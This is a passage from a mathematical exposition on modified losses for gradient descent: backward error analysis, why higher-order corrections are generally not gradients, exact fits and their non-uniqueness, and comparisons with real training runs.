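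The guarantee can also be extremely pessimistic. In the harmonic example, s is h, and δ can be almost 1 at t = 1, because the singularity is at t = 0. For h = 0.01, the theorem guarantees an error of at most about 0.000065, but optimal truncation of the series achieves an error below 10⁻²⁷⁰ε. The guaranteed exponent, 1/(6eh), is about a hundred times smaller than the true one, 2π/h. A modified loss may therefore be very accurate even when the step size fails the theorem's condition. With h = 1, the ratio s/δ is above 1, far over the limit, but the series cut off at h⁶ still predicts the first step to within 0.2 percent.

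### From one step to a whole run

These bounds all apply to a single step. Over a run, the later motion can increase or reduce the errors already made. In the harmonic example it leaves them unchanged, and later steps are more accurate because t is larger. The equation cut off at h⁶ has an error of 0.0017ε after one step and no more than 0.0018ε after any number of steps. With no corrections, the error rises from 0.307ε after one step to a limit of 0.577ε.

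Errors grow when nearby solutions move apart. Reich bounds the error after time T by a constant times e^(KT) × e^(−c/h), where K limits how quickly nearby solutions of the modified equation can separate. At T = c/(2hK), the error is still exponentially small, because the bound is a constant times e^(−c/(2h)). After T = c/(hK), the bound no longer guarantees that the error is small.

Hairer and Lubich give a finer result that depends on whether nearby solutions of the original equation approach each other, keep their distance or separate. For gradient flow, the curvature of the loss decides this, since two nearby points move together in a direction of positive curvature and apart in a direction of negative curvature. Their result then gives the following times, up to constant factors:

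| Curvature of the loss in the region | Time for which the error stays exponentially small | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Positive in every direction | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Zero in some directions, negative in none | 1/h² | 1/h³ |
| Negative in some directions | 1/h | 1/h² |

Neural network losses usually have some directions of negative curvature, so the last row applies for most of training. Suppose the error in one step is 10⁻¹⁰ and the curvature in some direction is −1. The error then grows by a factor of e per unit of time and reaches size 1 after about 23 units. With h = 0.01, that is about 2,300 steps, which is short for a training run. The error would stop growing if the parameters left the region of negative curvature, which may happen soon.

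Much of this growth comes from requiring the predicted path to start exactly where training started. At a saddle point, the gradient is zero and the loss curves up in some directions and down in others. Hairer and Lubich show that a suitable small shift in the starting point gives a solution of the modified equation that stays exponentially close to the steps for as long as they remain near the saddle. This requires that no direction have zero curvature, which often fails for networks with many redundant parameters. Still, the result means that the same function can score very differently under the predictive criterion depending on whether the error measure allows such a shift.

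Simulations of planets and molecules have guarantees that last much longer, for times that grow exponentially with 1/h. These guarantees cover the energy rather than the positions, and they hold only for certain methods, which don't include gradient descent.

### Where neural networks break the assumptions

Many networks use the activation function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its graph has a corner at zero, so the gradient of the loss jumps at the boundaries where a unit switches on or off for some training example. Between these boundaries the loss is usually analytic and the theory applies, but the theory doesn't cover a step that crosses one.

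The corrections can fail even when their series converges. For example, the function |x|, which is the sum of ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), has slope 1 to the right of zero and −1 to the left. Its second derivative is zero on both sides, so every correction is zero and only gradient flow is left. From x = 1.2 with h = 0.5, gradient descent goes to 0.7, 0.2 and −0.3, and then alternates between 0.2 and −0.3 forever. Gradient flow passes through 0.7 and 0.2, reaches zero and stays there. The series therefore gives the first two steps exactly but is off by 0.3 or 0.2 at every later step, however many terms we keep. Reducing h shrinks this error only in proportion to h.

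How accurate the corrections can be depends on how smooth the loss is. Gelfreich and Vieiro note in their 2024 paper that if a family of maps has m + 1 continuous derivatives, their construction gives an error of order m + 1 in the distance moved. A loss with a few continuous derivatives therefore supports a few corrections but not exponential accuracy. With ReLU, the gradient isn't continuous at the creases in the loss, so the result doesn't apply to a step that crosses one.

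Smooth activations such as tanh are analytic, but their singularities can be very close to the real parameters. The function tanh z is infinite at z = iπ/2. Suppose a unit computes tanh of a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, each of size 1. If the sum is zero, moving every weight by 0.0016 in an imaginary direction reaches the singularity, so δ must be below 0.0016. Gelfreich and Vieiro's bound then applies only if no weight moves by more than about 0.0001 in a step. This limit becomes stricter as the number of inputs grows.

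The theorems also assume that every step applies the same map, but random batches and learning-rate schedules change the map from step to step. If the batches come in the same order on every pass through the data, we can treat one pass as a single map, much as Smith and colleagues did for their first correction. But s is then the distance moved in a whole pass, which makes the exponential bound far weaker. If the batches are randomly reordered on each pass, no single map repeats, so the theorems don't apply to the individual run.

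The hardest condition to meet is probably the one on the step size. Hairer's *Challenges in Geometric Numerical Integration* gives an error bound whose exponent is proportional to 1/(ωh), where ω is the highest frequency in the solution, and notes that the analysis gives no information unless ωh is small. For gradient descent, the largest curvature λ plays a role similar to that of ω. On a parabola, s/δ is always larger than hλ, so Gelfreich and Vieiro's bound requires hλ to be below 0.061. Training with large steps often reaches the edge of stability, where hλ hovers near 2, far above that limit, and the parameters oscillate.

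Between these values, a modified equation may still work well even though no theorem supports it. Hairer describes a simulation of 100 interacting particles with ωh close to 1, where backward error analysis gives no guarantee. The simulation still conserved energy well, and Hairer reports that nobody has explained why.

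## Is every corrected equation still descent on some function?

A corrected equation with more than the first correction usually isn't descent on any function. The first correction is always minus the gradient of a function, but the second generally has a part that isn't the gradient of any function. Keeping that part improves the prediction, but then there is no modified loss.

A suitable truncation can come exponentially close to the steps of gradient descent, but in general it isn't the gradient flow of a modified loss. Barrett and Dherin prove their theorem for the first correction only, but in a remark on higher corrections they describe an optimal truncation as if it had a modified loss, writing that its "gradient flow is exponentially close to the steps of gradient descent".

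### Comparing cross-derivatives

If a vector field with components V₁ and V₂ is the gradient of a function of x and y, then ∂V₁/∂y must equal ∂V₂/∂x, because both are the function's mixed second derivative. With more parameters, the field's matrix of derivatives must be symmetric. Where this fails, adding up the slopes around a small closed loop gives a nonzero total. No function can have those slopes, because its value would have to change between leaving a point and returning to it.

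We want to know whether −f₂ = ⅓H²∇L + 1/12 ∇³L[∇L, ∇L] passes this test. The obvious candidate for the underlying function is a multiple of ∇LᵀH∇L, the dot product of the gradient with H∇L. It has three factors. Differentiating either of the two gradients gives H²∇L, and differentiating the Hessian gives the third-derivative term:

∇(∇LᵀH∇L) = 2H²∇L + ∇³L[∇L, ∇L].

The two terms appear in this gradient in the ratio 2 to 1, rather than 4 to 1 as in −f₂. Subtracting 1/12 of the gradient from −f₂ removes the third-derivative term and leaves H²∇L/6. So −f₂ is a gradient only where H²∇L is a gradient.

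Let M be the rate at which the Hessian H changes when the parameters move with velocity ∇L. The matrix of derivatives of H²∇L is HM plus symmetric terms, so it is symmetric only if HM = MH. When the eigenvalues of H are all different, this means that its eigenvectors don't rotate as the parameters move along the gradient. If two eigenvectors, with eigenvalues λ₁ and λ₂, rotate in the plane they span at a rate ω, the corresponding cross-derivatives of −f₂ differ by ω(λ₁ − λ₂)²/6.

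A small example is L = x + x²/2 + x²y/2. At the origin its gradient is (1, 0), and its curvature is 1 in the x direction and 0 in the y direction. Near the origin, leaving out squares and products of x and y,

−f₂ = (1/3 + x/3 + 2y/3, 1/12 + x/2).

The derivative of the first component with respect to y is 2/3, and the derivative of the second with respect to x is 1/2. They differ by 1/6, so −f₂ isn't a gradient. Both terms of lower order in h are gradients, so they can't cancel this difference.

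The same thing happens in the smallest model that resembles a network, which multiplies its input by two numbers, a and b. Barrett and Dherin tested their modified loss on this model. If the input and the target are both 1, the loss L is (ab − 1)²/2, and the cross-derivatives of −f₂ differ by (ab − 1)(a⁴ − b⁴)/3. At a = 2 and b = 1, this difference is 5. With h = 0.1, the cross-derivatives of the corrected velocity then differ by 0.05, while the mixed second derivative of L is 3. This small mismatch disappears as training approaches the curve of minima, because M is zero wherever the gradient is zero.

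For some losses, the problem does not arise. A quadratic loss has a constant Hessian, so M is zero everywhere. With a single parameter, there are no cross-derivatives to compare, and we can integrate any velocity to get a function. For the loss −x³/3, the equation with two corrections is gradient flow on −x³/3 + hx⁴/4 − 3h²x⁵/10. The problem also does not arise when the loss is a sum of separate functions of each parameter, because its directions of curvature are the same everywhere. The harmonic-number example has two parameters, and it had an exact modified loss only because we ignored terms of order ε², which is the order of the obstruction there.

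The predictive criterion needs "descent" in the strong sense, in which the function's gradient fixes the velocity. In a looser sense, descent is any motion along which some function falls. L itself falls under the corrected equations as long as the corrections together are smaller than the gradient of L. But many functions fall along any given path, and we can't predict which way the parameters will move just from knowing that one of them falls.

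### The same obstruction without a series

We can reach the same conclusion without expanding in powers of h by looking at how the endpoint of a step changes when we move its starting point. For one step of gradient descent, the matrix of these changes is I − hH, where I is the identity matrix. This matrix is always symmetric, so a small change in the starting y changes the final x by as much as an equal change in the starting x changes the final y.

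Gradient flow doesn't generally have this property. We can approximate it by many short steps, each with a symmetric matrix, and the matrix for the whole motion is the product of these matrices. Transposing a product of symmetric matrices reverses their order, so the product is symmetric only if reversing the order makes no difference. That usually requires the matrices to commute.

Two half-size steps on the example loss are enough to show the asymmetry. Starting from the origin, the first step moves x to −h/2, where the Hessian has off-diagonal entries of −h/2. Multiplying the Jacobians of the two steps gives off-diagonal entries of h²/4 and (h²/4)(1 − h/2), which differ by h³/8. With more and shorter steps, the difference approaches h³/6, the value for gradient flow. Adding any smooth correction of order h to L leaves this gradient-flow difference unchanged to leading order. So when h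 is small, no modified loss of this kind can reproduce the steps from every starting point near the origin. The part of f₂ that isn't a gradient cancels the h³/6 difference.

### Why simulations in mechanics do have a modified energy

The long-term energy guarantees for simulations of planets and molecules rely on a property that gradient descent lacks. In mechanics, the equations of motion come from an energy function E. The position q changes at the rate ∂E/∂p, and the momentum p at the rate −∂E/∂q. A velocity field of this form is called Hamiltonian. Some numerical methods, called symplectic, preserve the geometric structure that every Hamiltonian motion preserves.

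A weight on a spring has energy E = (p² + q²)/2. One symplectic method replaces p by p − hq, then q by q + hp, using the new p. This method conserves (p² + q²)/2 − hpq/2 exactly. If h = 0.1 and the weight starts at rest, the true energy stays within about 5 percent of its initial value forever. With the same h, Euler's method, which uses the old p in both updates, multiplies the energy by 1.01 at every step, so the energy nearly triples in 100 steps.

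This holds beyond springs. Hairer's *Backward analysis of numerical integrators and symplectic methods* proves that, for a broad class of symplectic methods, the modified equation of a Hamiltonian system is again Hamiltonian. There is a modified energy at every order, even though the full series may diverge.

We can follow a vector field F for a short time s, then a field G, then F backwards, then G backwards, each for the same time. If the order of the motions doesn't matter, we end up where we began. Otherwise we are displaced by approximately s² times a third vector field, called the Lie bracket of F and G. *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning from a backward error analysis* (Dherin, 2023) gives its formula as G′F − F′G, where the primes denote matrices of derivatives. A collection of vector fields is a Lie algebra if it contains all sums, multiples and brackets of its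 members.

Hamiltonian fields form a Lie algebra. As *On Symplectic Reduction in Classical Mechanics* explains, the bracket of two Hamiltonian fields is again Hamiltonian, with an energy computable from the two original energies. Reich uses this kind of structure to prove that every correction is Hamiltonian. If the corrections found so far are Hamiltonian, then following the corrected equation for time h is a symplectic map, and so is one step of the method. The next correction is the leading mismatch between these two maps, and Reich shows that it is also Hamiltonian.

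Gradient fields don't form a Lie algebra, because the bracket of two gradients need not be a gradient. For example, the gradients of x²/2 and xy are (x, 0) and (y, x), and their bracket is (−y, x), which circulates around the origin. No function has that gradient, because its value would have to increase all the way around a circle and still return to where it started. For linear fields with matrices A and B, the bracket is AB − BA up to a sign, a special case that *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) also notes. The gradient of a quadratic function has a symmetric matrix, and AB − BA is antisymmetric when A and B are symmetric, so the bracket of two such gradients is a pure rotation or zero.

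Kazandjian, Mohsen and Pozzoli (2026) prove in *The Lie algebra generated by gradient vector fields* that on a smooth compact space, such as a sphere, you can build every smooth vector field from gradient fields by repeatedly taking brackets and adding the results. So gradient fields don't belong to some larger Lie algebra that would still restrict the corrections. They cite an earlier, approximate version of the result for ordinary Euclidean space.

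The contrast with mechanics explains why Reich's proof doesn't carry over to gradient descent, but it doesn't prove that the corrections stop being gradients. Reich points out that time-reversible equations don't form a Lie algebra either, yet their corrections remain time-reversible under a time-reversible method. We therefore need the explicit example with cross-derivatives 2/3 and 1/2 to show that corrections to gradient descent aren't always gradients.

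### Momentum and changing batches

Most practical training adds momentum, which means that each update follows a running sum of past gradients. In the heavy-ball version, the weight of each past gradient shrinks by a factor β at every step. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *Modified Loss of Momentum Gradient Descent*, derive the modified equation for this method at every order. After the early steps, the equation with one correction approaches a gradient flow whose modified loss again penalizes ‖∇L‖². The next correction approaches

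−[⅓(1 + 4β + β²)H²∇L + 1/12 (1 + 10β + β²)∇³L[∇L, ∇L]] / (1 − β)⁵,

and Cattaneo and Shigida remark that this is in general not a gradient. Setting β to zero recovers f₂.

Subtracting the matching multiple of ∇(∇LᵀH∇L), as before, leaves H²∇L/(6(1 − β)³). At the common setting β = 0.9, this is a thousand times the leftover for plain gradient descent with the same h. Comparing them at the same h is a little unfair, because momentum also moves the parameters about ten times as far per step. Plain gradient descent with step size 10h would have the same leftover displacement per step.

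Random batches cause trouble one order earlier. Dherin considers one step on a loss L₁ followed by one step on a loss L₂, as when two successive batches differ. The modified equation for the pair is gradient flow on

L₁ + L₂ + (h/4)‖∇L₁‖² + (h/4)‖∇L₂‖²,

plus h/2 times the Lie bracket of ∇L₁ and ∇L₂. The bracket generally isn't a gradient, so here even the first correction may have no modified loss. Dherin's abstract lists the bracket among the terms of a modified loss, but in the theorem it is a separate term in the velocity.

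Swapping the two batches reverses the sign of the bracket, so it cancels when we average over both orders. This is why Smith and colleagues could find a modified loss for the average over all orders of the batches. A single run uses only one order, so its brackets remain. Dherin expects the brackets to be small when the batches come from the same task and large when the task changes, and conjectures that they contribute to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one.

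### Taking the nearest gradient

If the corrected velocity −V isn't a gradient, we could replace it with the closest gradient field, −∇Φ, by choosing the function Φ that minimizes the average of ‖V − ∇Φ‖². *Bounds and regularity of Solutions of Planar Div-curl Problems* (2016) describes this as a projection, like dropping a perpendicular from a point to a plane. The remainder, V − ∇Φ, circulates without converging or diverging anywhere.

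An average requires a weighting, which determines how much the fit in each part of parameter space counts. Different weightings generally give different functions. Consider again the example loss, and fit −f₂ on a small bell-shaped cloud of points around the origin. The two cross-derivatives are 2/3 and 1/2, but a function can have only one mixed derivative:

| Shape of the cloud | Mixed derivative of the best-fitting function |
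|---|---|
| Three times as wide in x as in y | 0.517 |
| Round | 0.583 |
| Three times as wide in y as in x | 0.650 |

In other fields, the weighting often comes from the problem. *Fluid Mixing and Incompressible Optimal Transport* (2026) uses one weighting for the constraint that the fluid is incompressible and another for the equation for how its density moves. *Long-time convergence of an adaptive biasing force method* (2015) introduces a weighted projection to simplify the calculations in a convergence proof. For training, it seems natural to weight each region by how often runs visit it. This frequency depends on the distribution of starting points, so changing only that distribution could change the supposed objective.

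The projection also doesn't gain an order of accuracy. Some of f₂ is still missing, so the error after one step is generally of order h³, as it is for the first modified loss, though it may be smaller. Adding ch²∇LᵀH∇L to the first modified loss, with a fixed c, avoids the weighting, but no c is best in every case. Setting c = 1/12 matches the third-derivative term, while c = 1/6 matches the Hessian term and so is right for quadratic losses. At the origin of the example, the error after one step is about 0.34h³ without the extra term, 0.17h³ with c = 1/12 and 0.08h³ with c = 1/6. At a point where H∇L is zero but the third-derivative term isn't, c = 1/12 is more accurate.

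### Letting the function change at every step

Rosca and Deisenroth keep the accuracy by letting the function change from step to step. They observe that matching a single step to a given order constrains the new correction only at the point where the step begins. Elsewhere we can choose the correction freely and let it depend on that starting point, so we can pick one that is a gradient.

For two steps on different batches, their modified loss contains the average loss, a penalty on its squared gradient, and a new term. This term is −h/2 times the dot product of the second batch's gradient at the current parameters and the first batch's gradient at the parameters where the pair of steps began. It lowers the loss where the two gradients point the same way. The modified loss matches the two steps with an error of order h³, without averaging over both possible sequences of the batches. Rosca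 and Deisenroth use the same approach for pairs of networks that train against each other, where the first correction often isn't a gradient either.

These losses can help explain what a particular step does, which is how Rosca and Deisenroth use them. They are much less suitable as objectives, because each one contains the parameters from which its steps started, so the function changes when the next steps begin.

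If we allow this much freedom, the predictive criterion also becomes too easy to satisfy. For a step that starts at x₀, we can choose the function F(x) = ∇L(x₀) · x, whose graph is a tilted plane. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so gradient flow on it moves at the constant velocity −∇L(x₀) and after time h lands exactly where gradient descent does. A million such planes would perfectly predict a run of a million steps, for any loss and step size, but together they only list the gradients that training used.

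## Could some other function fit the steps exactly, and would it be the only one?

As the harmonic-number example showed, a divergent series doesn't rule out an exact fit. For other losses, the answer depends mostly on which runs the function has to predict. We can nearly always build an exact fit for a single finite run, but so many functions fit that we learn almost nothing from finding one. There is usually no exact fit for the runs from every starting point in a region. Except where stated, the law of motion here is gradient flow on a function that doesn't change with time.

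### One finite run

Suppose training has at least two parameters and produces the points x₀, x₁, …, x_N, all different. We can build a function F whose gradient flow passes through each of them on schedule:

1. Draw a smooth curve γ(t) that is at xₙ at time nh, never stops and never crosses itself.
2. On the curve, let F fall at a rate equal to the squared speed, so that F(γ(t)) = −∫₀ᵗ ‖γ′(s)‖² ds.
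3. Surround the curve with a thin tube, slice the tube at right angles to the curve, and give F a single value on each slice.
4. Outside the tube, blend F smoothly into any function at all.

On the curve, F has zero slope in directions perpendicular to the curve, so its gradient points along the curve. Moving with velocity γ′ lowers F at the rate ‖γ′‖², so −∇F equals γ′. Gradient flow from x₀ therefore follows the curve and reaches each xₙ at time nh.

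For example, if L = (x² + y²)/2 and h = 1.5, each step multiplies the parameters by −0.5. A run from (1, 0) goes to (−0.5, 0) and then to (0.25, 0), jumping over the minimum each time. A spiral that makes half a turn and halves its distance from the origin in each step joins these points without crossing itself. The F built on this spiral falls by 3.73 during the first step, while L falls by only 0.375.

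The construction uses only the list of points, not L. It would work as well for points chosen at random, so an exact fit to one run is no evidence that the function has anything to do with training. We can also vary the curve between the points and the blending outside the tube, which gives an unlimited number of exact fits.

With one parameter, a path can turn back only by retracing itself, which a gradient flow can't do, so no gradient flow can follow a run that overshoots and turns back. If the run keeps moving in one direction, infinitely many functions again fit exactly, because the flow can have any positive speed between steps as long as it crosses each interval in time h.

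An infinite run can restrict the choice of F much more than a finite one. *Reading analytic invariants of parabolic diffeomorphisms from their orbits* (Klimeš, Mardešić and colleagues, 2021) notes that one infinite run converging to a stationary point determines an analytic map of one variable, because two analytic functions that agree at infinitely many points converging to a limit must agree everywhere near it. With one parameter, an analytic F that fits such a run must therefore fit every nearby run.

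### Every starting point near a minimum

No twice-differentiable F can exactly predict gradient descent from all starting points near a minimum of L where some curvature λ satisfies hλ > 1. Gradient descent stays at the minimum, so gradient flow on F must be there again after time h. Since F falls whenever the flow moves, the flow can't leave and return, so the minimum is also a stationary point of F. Let B be the Hessian of F there. Over time h, the flow multiplies small displacements by the matrix e^(−hB), whose eigenvalues are all positive because B is symmetric. But one step of gradient descent multiplies a small displacement along the direction with curvature λ by 1 − hλ, which is negative, so the two can't match.

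A flow that doesn't come from a function can sometimes fit the steps exactly. Zhang (2011), in *The embedding flows of C^∞ hyperbolic diffeomorphisms*, determined which smooth maps of the plane come from a smooth flow near a stationary point, assuming that no eigenvalue of the map's matrix there has size 1. They are the maps whose matrix either has no negative eigenvalues or is a negative multiple of the identity. The second case includes the round bowl above, where a single flow made of spirals reproduces the runs from every starting point. But its velocity field circulates around the origin, so it isn't the gradient of any function, even though we can build a function around a single spiral.

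If hλ is between 0 and 1 in every direction, the eigenvalues of the gradient step, 1 − hλ, are all positive. Zhang proves that an exact smooth flow then exists near the minimum. With one parameter, this flow is always gradient flow on some function. With more parameters, it usually isn't, because the velocity field of a gradient flow must have a symmetric Jacobian.

Here is an exact fit for a loss that isn't quadratic. Let L = x²/2 − x³/3 and h = 1. One step replaces x by x − (x − x²) = x², so a run from 0.9 goes to 0.81 and then to 0.656. The formula x(t) = x₀^(2^t) squares x in every unit of time, and it describes gradient flow on

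F(x) = ¼ ln 2 × x²(1 − 2 ln x).

This fits every step from every positive starting point. Its curvature becomes infinite at the minimum, x = 0, where hλ is exactly 1.

### The embedding problem

The embedding problem asks whether a given map is the result of following some flow for a fixed time. *Vector fields generate few diffeomorphisms* (Palis, 1974) proved that few maps are. As stated in *Embedding smooth and formal diffeomorphisms through the Jordan-Chevalley decomposition* (Ribón, 2018), the result is that the continuously differentiable, invertible maps of a compact space that come from such a flow form a meagre set. A meagre set is small in roughly the way the rational numbers are small within the real line, but it can still contain maps arbitrarily close to every map.

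Palis's theorem concerns typical maps, so it doesn't rule out that the rather special maps produced by gradient descent are all exceptions. A loss with one parameter shows why they usually aren't. Suppose it has a minimum next to a maximum, with hλ below 1 at the minimum. Near the minimum, a twice-differentiable F is approximately a parabola, and the steps there determine its curvature. Every run between the two points eventually comes close to the minimum, and F has to reproduce the timing of all these runs. This determines F, up to a constant, all the way back to the maximum. Following the steps backwards, towards the maximum, determines F in the same way from its curvature there. The two answers generally differ, though only very slightly when h is small. When they differ, no F is both exact between the two points and twice differentiable at both.

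Maps with enough conserved quantities are an exception. Zhang (2014), in *Analytic Integrable Systems*, proves that an analytic invertible map comes from an analytic flow if it conserves one fewer independent quantity than it has variables. Gradient descent rarely conserves that many, but it does for the model that multiplies its input by two numbers, a and b, near the model's curve of minima. All the points of one run lead to the same endpoint on the curve, so the endpoint is a conserved quantity, and two parameters require only one. An exact flow therefore exists near the curve when h is small, but the symmetric-matrix argument still rules out a modified loss close to L.

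### An analytic fit for x³/3

A stationary point with zero curvature can be enough to prevent an exact analytic fit. For example, L = x³/3 is flat at x = 0 but has no minimum there, and one step of gradient descent is x → x − hx².

A slightly different loss, with slope x²/(1 + hx), has x³/3 as an exact modified loss. One gradient descent step of size h takes x to x/(1 + hx), which adds h to 1/x, and gradient flow on x³/3 also increases 1/x by h in time h. The two match from every positive starting point and from negative starting points near zero.

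No analytic function fits the steps exactly for x³/3 itself. *Logarithms of iteration matrices* (2010) cites a theorem of Baker and Szekeres about maps that are analytic on the whole complex plane, except possibly at isolated points where they become infinite. If such a map fixes 0 and has slope 1 there, it comes from an analytic flow near 0 only if it has the form z/(1 − cz). The gradient descent step x − hx² doesn't have this form. The paper also cites a theorem of Erdős and Jabotinsky that a map with slope 1 at 0 has an analytic flow exactly when the series for the flow's velocity converges. So in this case divergence does rule out an exact analytic fit. According to *Explicit expressions for iterates of power series* (2024), most power series met in practice also have no analytic flow.

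The problem is that there are two exact answers, one on each side of zero. *Extension of formal conjugations between diffeomorphisms* (Ribón, 2018) describes them in the complex plane. For x − hx², two wide sectors together surround the origin, one containing the small positive numbers and the other the small negative ones. Each sector has exactly one analytic velocity field that reproduces the steps and has the backward-error series as its asymptotic series. The sectors overlap above and below zero, where the two fields generally disagree.

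On the imaginary axis, the disagreement between the two fields shrinks roughly like e^(−2π/(h|x|)) as x approaches zero, so it does not appear at any power of h. The Écalle–Voronin invariants are numbers that describe this disagreement, and an analytic flow exists exactly when they are trivial, which here means that the two fields agree. Klimeš and colleagues prove that one infinite run determines these invariants. For this map, they add up e^(−s/(hxₙ)) over all the points of the run, extend the sum to complex values of s, and read off the invariants from its singularities at multiples of 2πi.

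On the real line, the two answers join at zero into one infinitely differentiable function, because they have the same series there and so all their derivatives match. Gradient flow on that function reproduces every step of gradient descent on x³/3 near zero. Whether an exact fit exists depends on whether we permit smooth functions that aren't analytic. We can't decide whether to permit them by predicting the steps, since both analytic and non-analytic functions could fit the steps.

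### Waves that leave every prediction unchanged

An exact fit, where one exists, may not be unique. In the harmonic-number example, with modified loss −t − εy·b(t) and h = 1, only the area under b over each step affects the values of y at the ends of the steps. We can therefore add to the trigamma function any wave that repeats with each step and averages to zero, such as a multiple of sin(2πt), and still fit the steps exactly.

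The functions can differ a lot between the steps. If we add 10 sin(2πt) and start at t = 1 with y = 0, gradient flow takes y up to about 3.8ε halfway through the first step and then down to exactly ε at the end. Gradient descent has no positions between its steps, so we couldn't use any training run to show that this modified loss is wrong.

We can remove the freedom by requiring b to be non-negative for all positive t, so that y never moves backwards. The proof takes two lines:

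- If b is another continuous exact choice, b minus the trigamma function has zero area over every interval of length 1, so it repeats with period 1 and averages to zero.
- Unless this wave is zero everywhere, it is negative at some t and equally negative at t + 1, t + 2 and so on, while the trigamma function falls towards zero, so b eventually becomes negative.

The non-negativity rule works only because we apply it to arbitrarily large t. If training covers only values of t from 1 to 10, the trigamma function stays above 0.105, and we can add a wave of height 0.1 without making b negative. The rule also fails if we add −εy to the original loss. Every step then moves y by an extra ε, the exact b increases by 1, and we can add waves of height up to 1 however large t gets. The rule selects a single function in the original example because the steps in y happen to shrink towards zero, which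 isn't a reason to use it for other losses.

### Borel summation

Borel summation is a more general rule. It assigns a value to many divergent series whose terms grow like factorials. For the series in the harmonic-number example,

b(t) = 1/t + 1/(2t²) + 1/(6t³) − 1/(30t⁵) + …,

we first divide the coefficient of 1/tⁿ⁺¹ by n! and make the result the coefficient of sⁿ in a new series. This gives 1 + s/2 + s²/12 − s⁴/720 + …, which converges near s = 0 to s/(1 − e^(−s)). We then multiply this function by e^(−st) and integrate over s from zero to infinity. The integral of sⁿe^(−st) is n!/tⁿ⁺¹, so this step puts the factorials back.

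To evaluate the integral, we write 1/(1 − e^(−s)) as 1 + e^(−s) + e^(−2s) + … and integrate each term. The result is 1/t² + 1/(t + 1)² + 1/(t + 2)² + …, which is the trigamma function again. Borel summation excludes the waves because sin(2πt) grows exponentially as t moves away from the real line in the complex plane, while the Borel sum stays close to the first few terms of the series when t is large.

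This rule is better justified than non-negativity because it requires no assumption about which way a parameter moves and works beyond this example. According to *Logarithms of iteration matrices*, Écalle showed that the series for a map with slope 1 at its fixed point is always Borel summable. For x³/3, Borel summation gives the two exact answers on either side of zero. *The resurgent character of the Fatou coordinates of a simple parabolic germ* (2013) uses the same method to construct Fatou coordinates, which are functions that increase by exactly 1 at every step and so count the steps of the run.

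The answer can still depend on the direction of integration. In the harmonic-number example, integrating over negative s gives a different exact b for negative t. The two versions of b, extended to complex t, differ by π²/sin²(πt), which has period 1 and so is another of the waves that leave predictions unchanged. If the transformed series has a singularity on the path of integration, we also have to choose which side to pass it on, and the two choices usually give slightly different sums.

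It isn't clear that the rule would apply to a network. Ribón notes in *Extension of formal conjugations between diffeomorphisms* that the theory of divergent series in several variables is much more difficult and still evolving. Where no flow fits the whole region, no summation method can produce one. Where Borel summation does work, it chooses a function for its behaviour at complex values of the parameters, which training never reaches. That choice doesn't improve the predictions, since they stay the same whichever wave we add.

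Near an ordinary minimum, a simpler rule may be enough. Recall that for x²/2 with h = 0.5, gradient flow on 0.693x² halves x at every step. It isn't the only exact fit. For positive x, a function with slope

F′(x) = 2 ln 2 × x / (1 + ½ cos(2π log₂ x))

also halves x in time 0.5, because halving x lowers log₂ x by 1 and takes the cosine through one full wave. But F′(x)/x keeps swinging between 0.92 and 2.77 as x approaches zero, so F has no second derivative at the minimum. If we require one, only 0.693x² is left, up to a constant.

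This seems a more reasonable requirement, since we already expect a loss to be smooth at its minimum. With one parameter and hλ between 0 and 1, it selects exactly one function near any such minimum. It doesn't apply to the harmonic-number example, which has no stationary point. If we also impose it at a neighbouring maximum, it usually excludes every exact fit, for the reason given above.

### Changing the form of the equation

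So far the equation has had a fixed form, in which the current position alone determines the velocity. Oliver and Vasylkevych (2012), in *A new construction of modified equations for variational integrators*, write that modified equations are "clearly not unique", because one can use the equation itself to rewrite its higher-order terms. They study simulations of waves, where the usual corrections introduce artificially fast oscillations. Rewriting the terms can remove these oscillations, but careless rewriting generally destroys the Hamiltonian structure.

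For gradient descent, the first correction to the velocity is −(h/2)H∇L. Along gradient flow, H∇L is the acceleration, up to terms of order h. Replacing it with the actual acceleration x″ gives

(h/2)x″ + x′ = −∇L.

This is the equation for a ball of mass h/2 rolling with friction on the original loss. It is accurate to the same order in h as gradient flow on the first modified loss, if we choose the initial velocity to avoid an extra, rapidly decaying motion. On the parabola x²/2 with h = 0.1, one step of gradient descent from x = 1 reaches 0.9, while the ball reaches 0.8998 and gradient flow on the modified loss reaches 0.9003. We can therefore put the correction in either the loss or the law of motion.

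We can also let the velocity depend on time. Reich cites Fiedler and Scheurle's result that the steps of a numerical method exactly follow an equation whose velocity varies periodically in time, with one period per step. Reich adds that for an analytic map, we can choose the equation so that the periodic part is exponentially small. The rest of the velocity usually isn't a gradient, for the same reason the higher corrections aren't.

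If we allow a larger periodic part, we can write down an exact equation for gradient descent that is always descent on a function. Let the parameters move in a straight line at constant speed during each step. At time t after the start of the step, a run that started the step at x has reached z = x − t∇L(x). Define

Fₜ(z) = L(x) − (t/2)‖∇L(x)‖².

Differentiating Fₜ at z gives ∇L(x), which is minus the velocity of the straight-line motion. Following −∇Fₜ for time h, then resetting the function to L for the next step, therefore reproduces gradient descent exactly. This works for any number of parameters and from every starting point in a convex region where the largest curvature is below 1/h, because the straight paths then don't meet before the step ends.

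For the parabola x²/2 with h = 0.5, the curvature of Fₜ rises from 1 to 2 during each step. Its average over the step is 2 ln 2, or about 1.386, which is the curvature of the exact modified loss. For a general loss, averaging Fₜ over a step gives the first modified loss, L + (h/4)‖∇L‖², up to terms of order h².

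## How well do modified losses predict real training runs?

On small networks, gradient flow on the first modified loss lands closer to each step of gradient descent than gradient flow on L does, but a substantial gap remains. Few researchers have measured this. Most of the evidence for modified losses comes from two other kinds of experiment. Some check whether larger steps move training in the direction the penalty favours, for example towards smaller gradients. Others add the penalty to the loss by hand and check whether the network does better on new data. Under the predictive criterion, only a closer trajectory is direct evidence, because a penalty can push in the right direction, or be useful to add, without predicting the path well.

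### Measuring the path

Barrett and Dherin compared paths only in the model that multiplies its input by two numbers, a and b. With an input of 1 and a target of 0.6, they started from a = 2.8 and b = 3.5 and found that gradient descent with h = 0.025 stays closer to gradient flow on the modified loss than to gradient flow on L. We can estimate how much closer by comparing the endpoints. All three paths stop on the curve ab = 0.6, at b = 2.12 for gradient flow on L, 2.05 for gradient flow on the modified loss, and 2.02 for gradient descent. The modified loss removes about 70 percent of the error in the endpoint. The rest comes from later corrections, which matter here because hλ, the step size times the largest curvature, is about 0.7 at the start.

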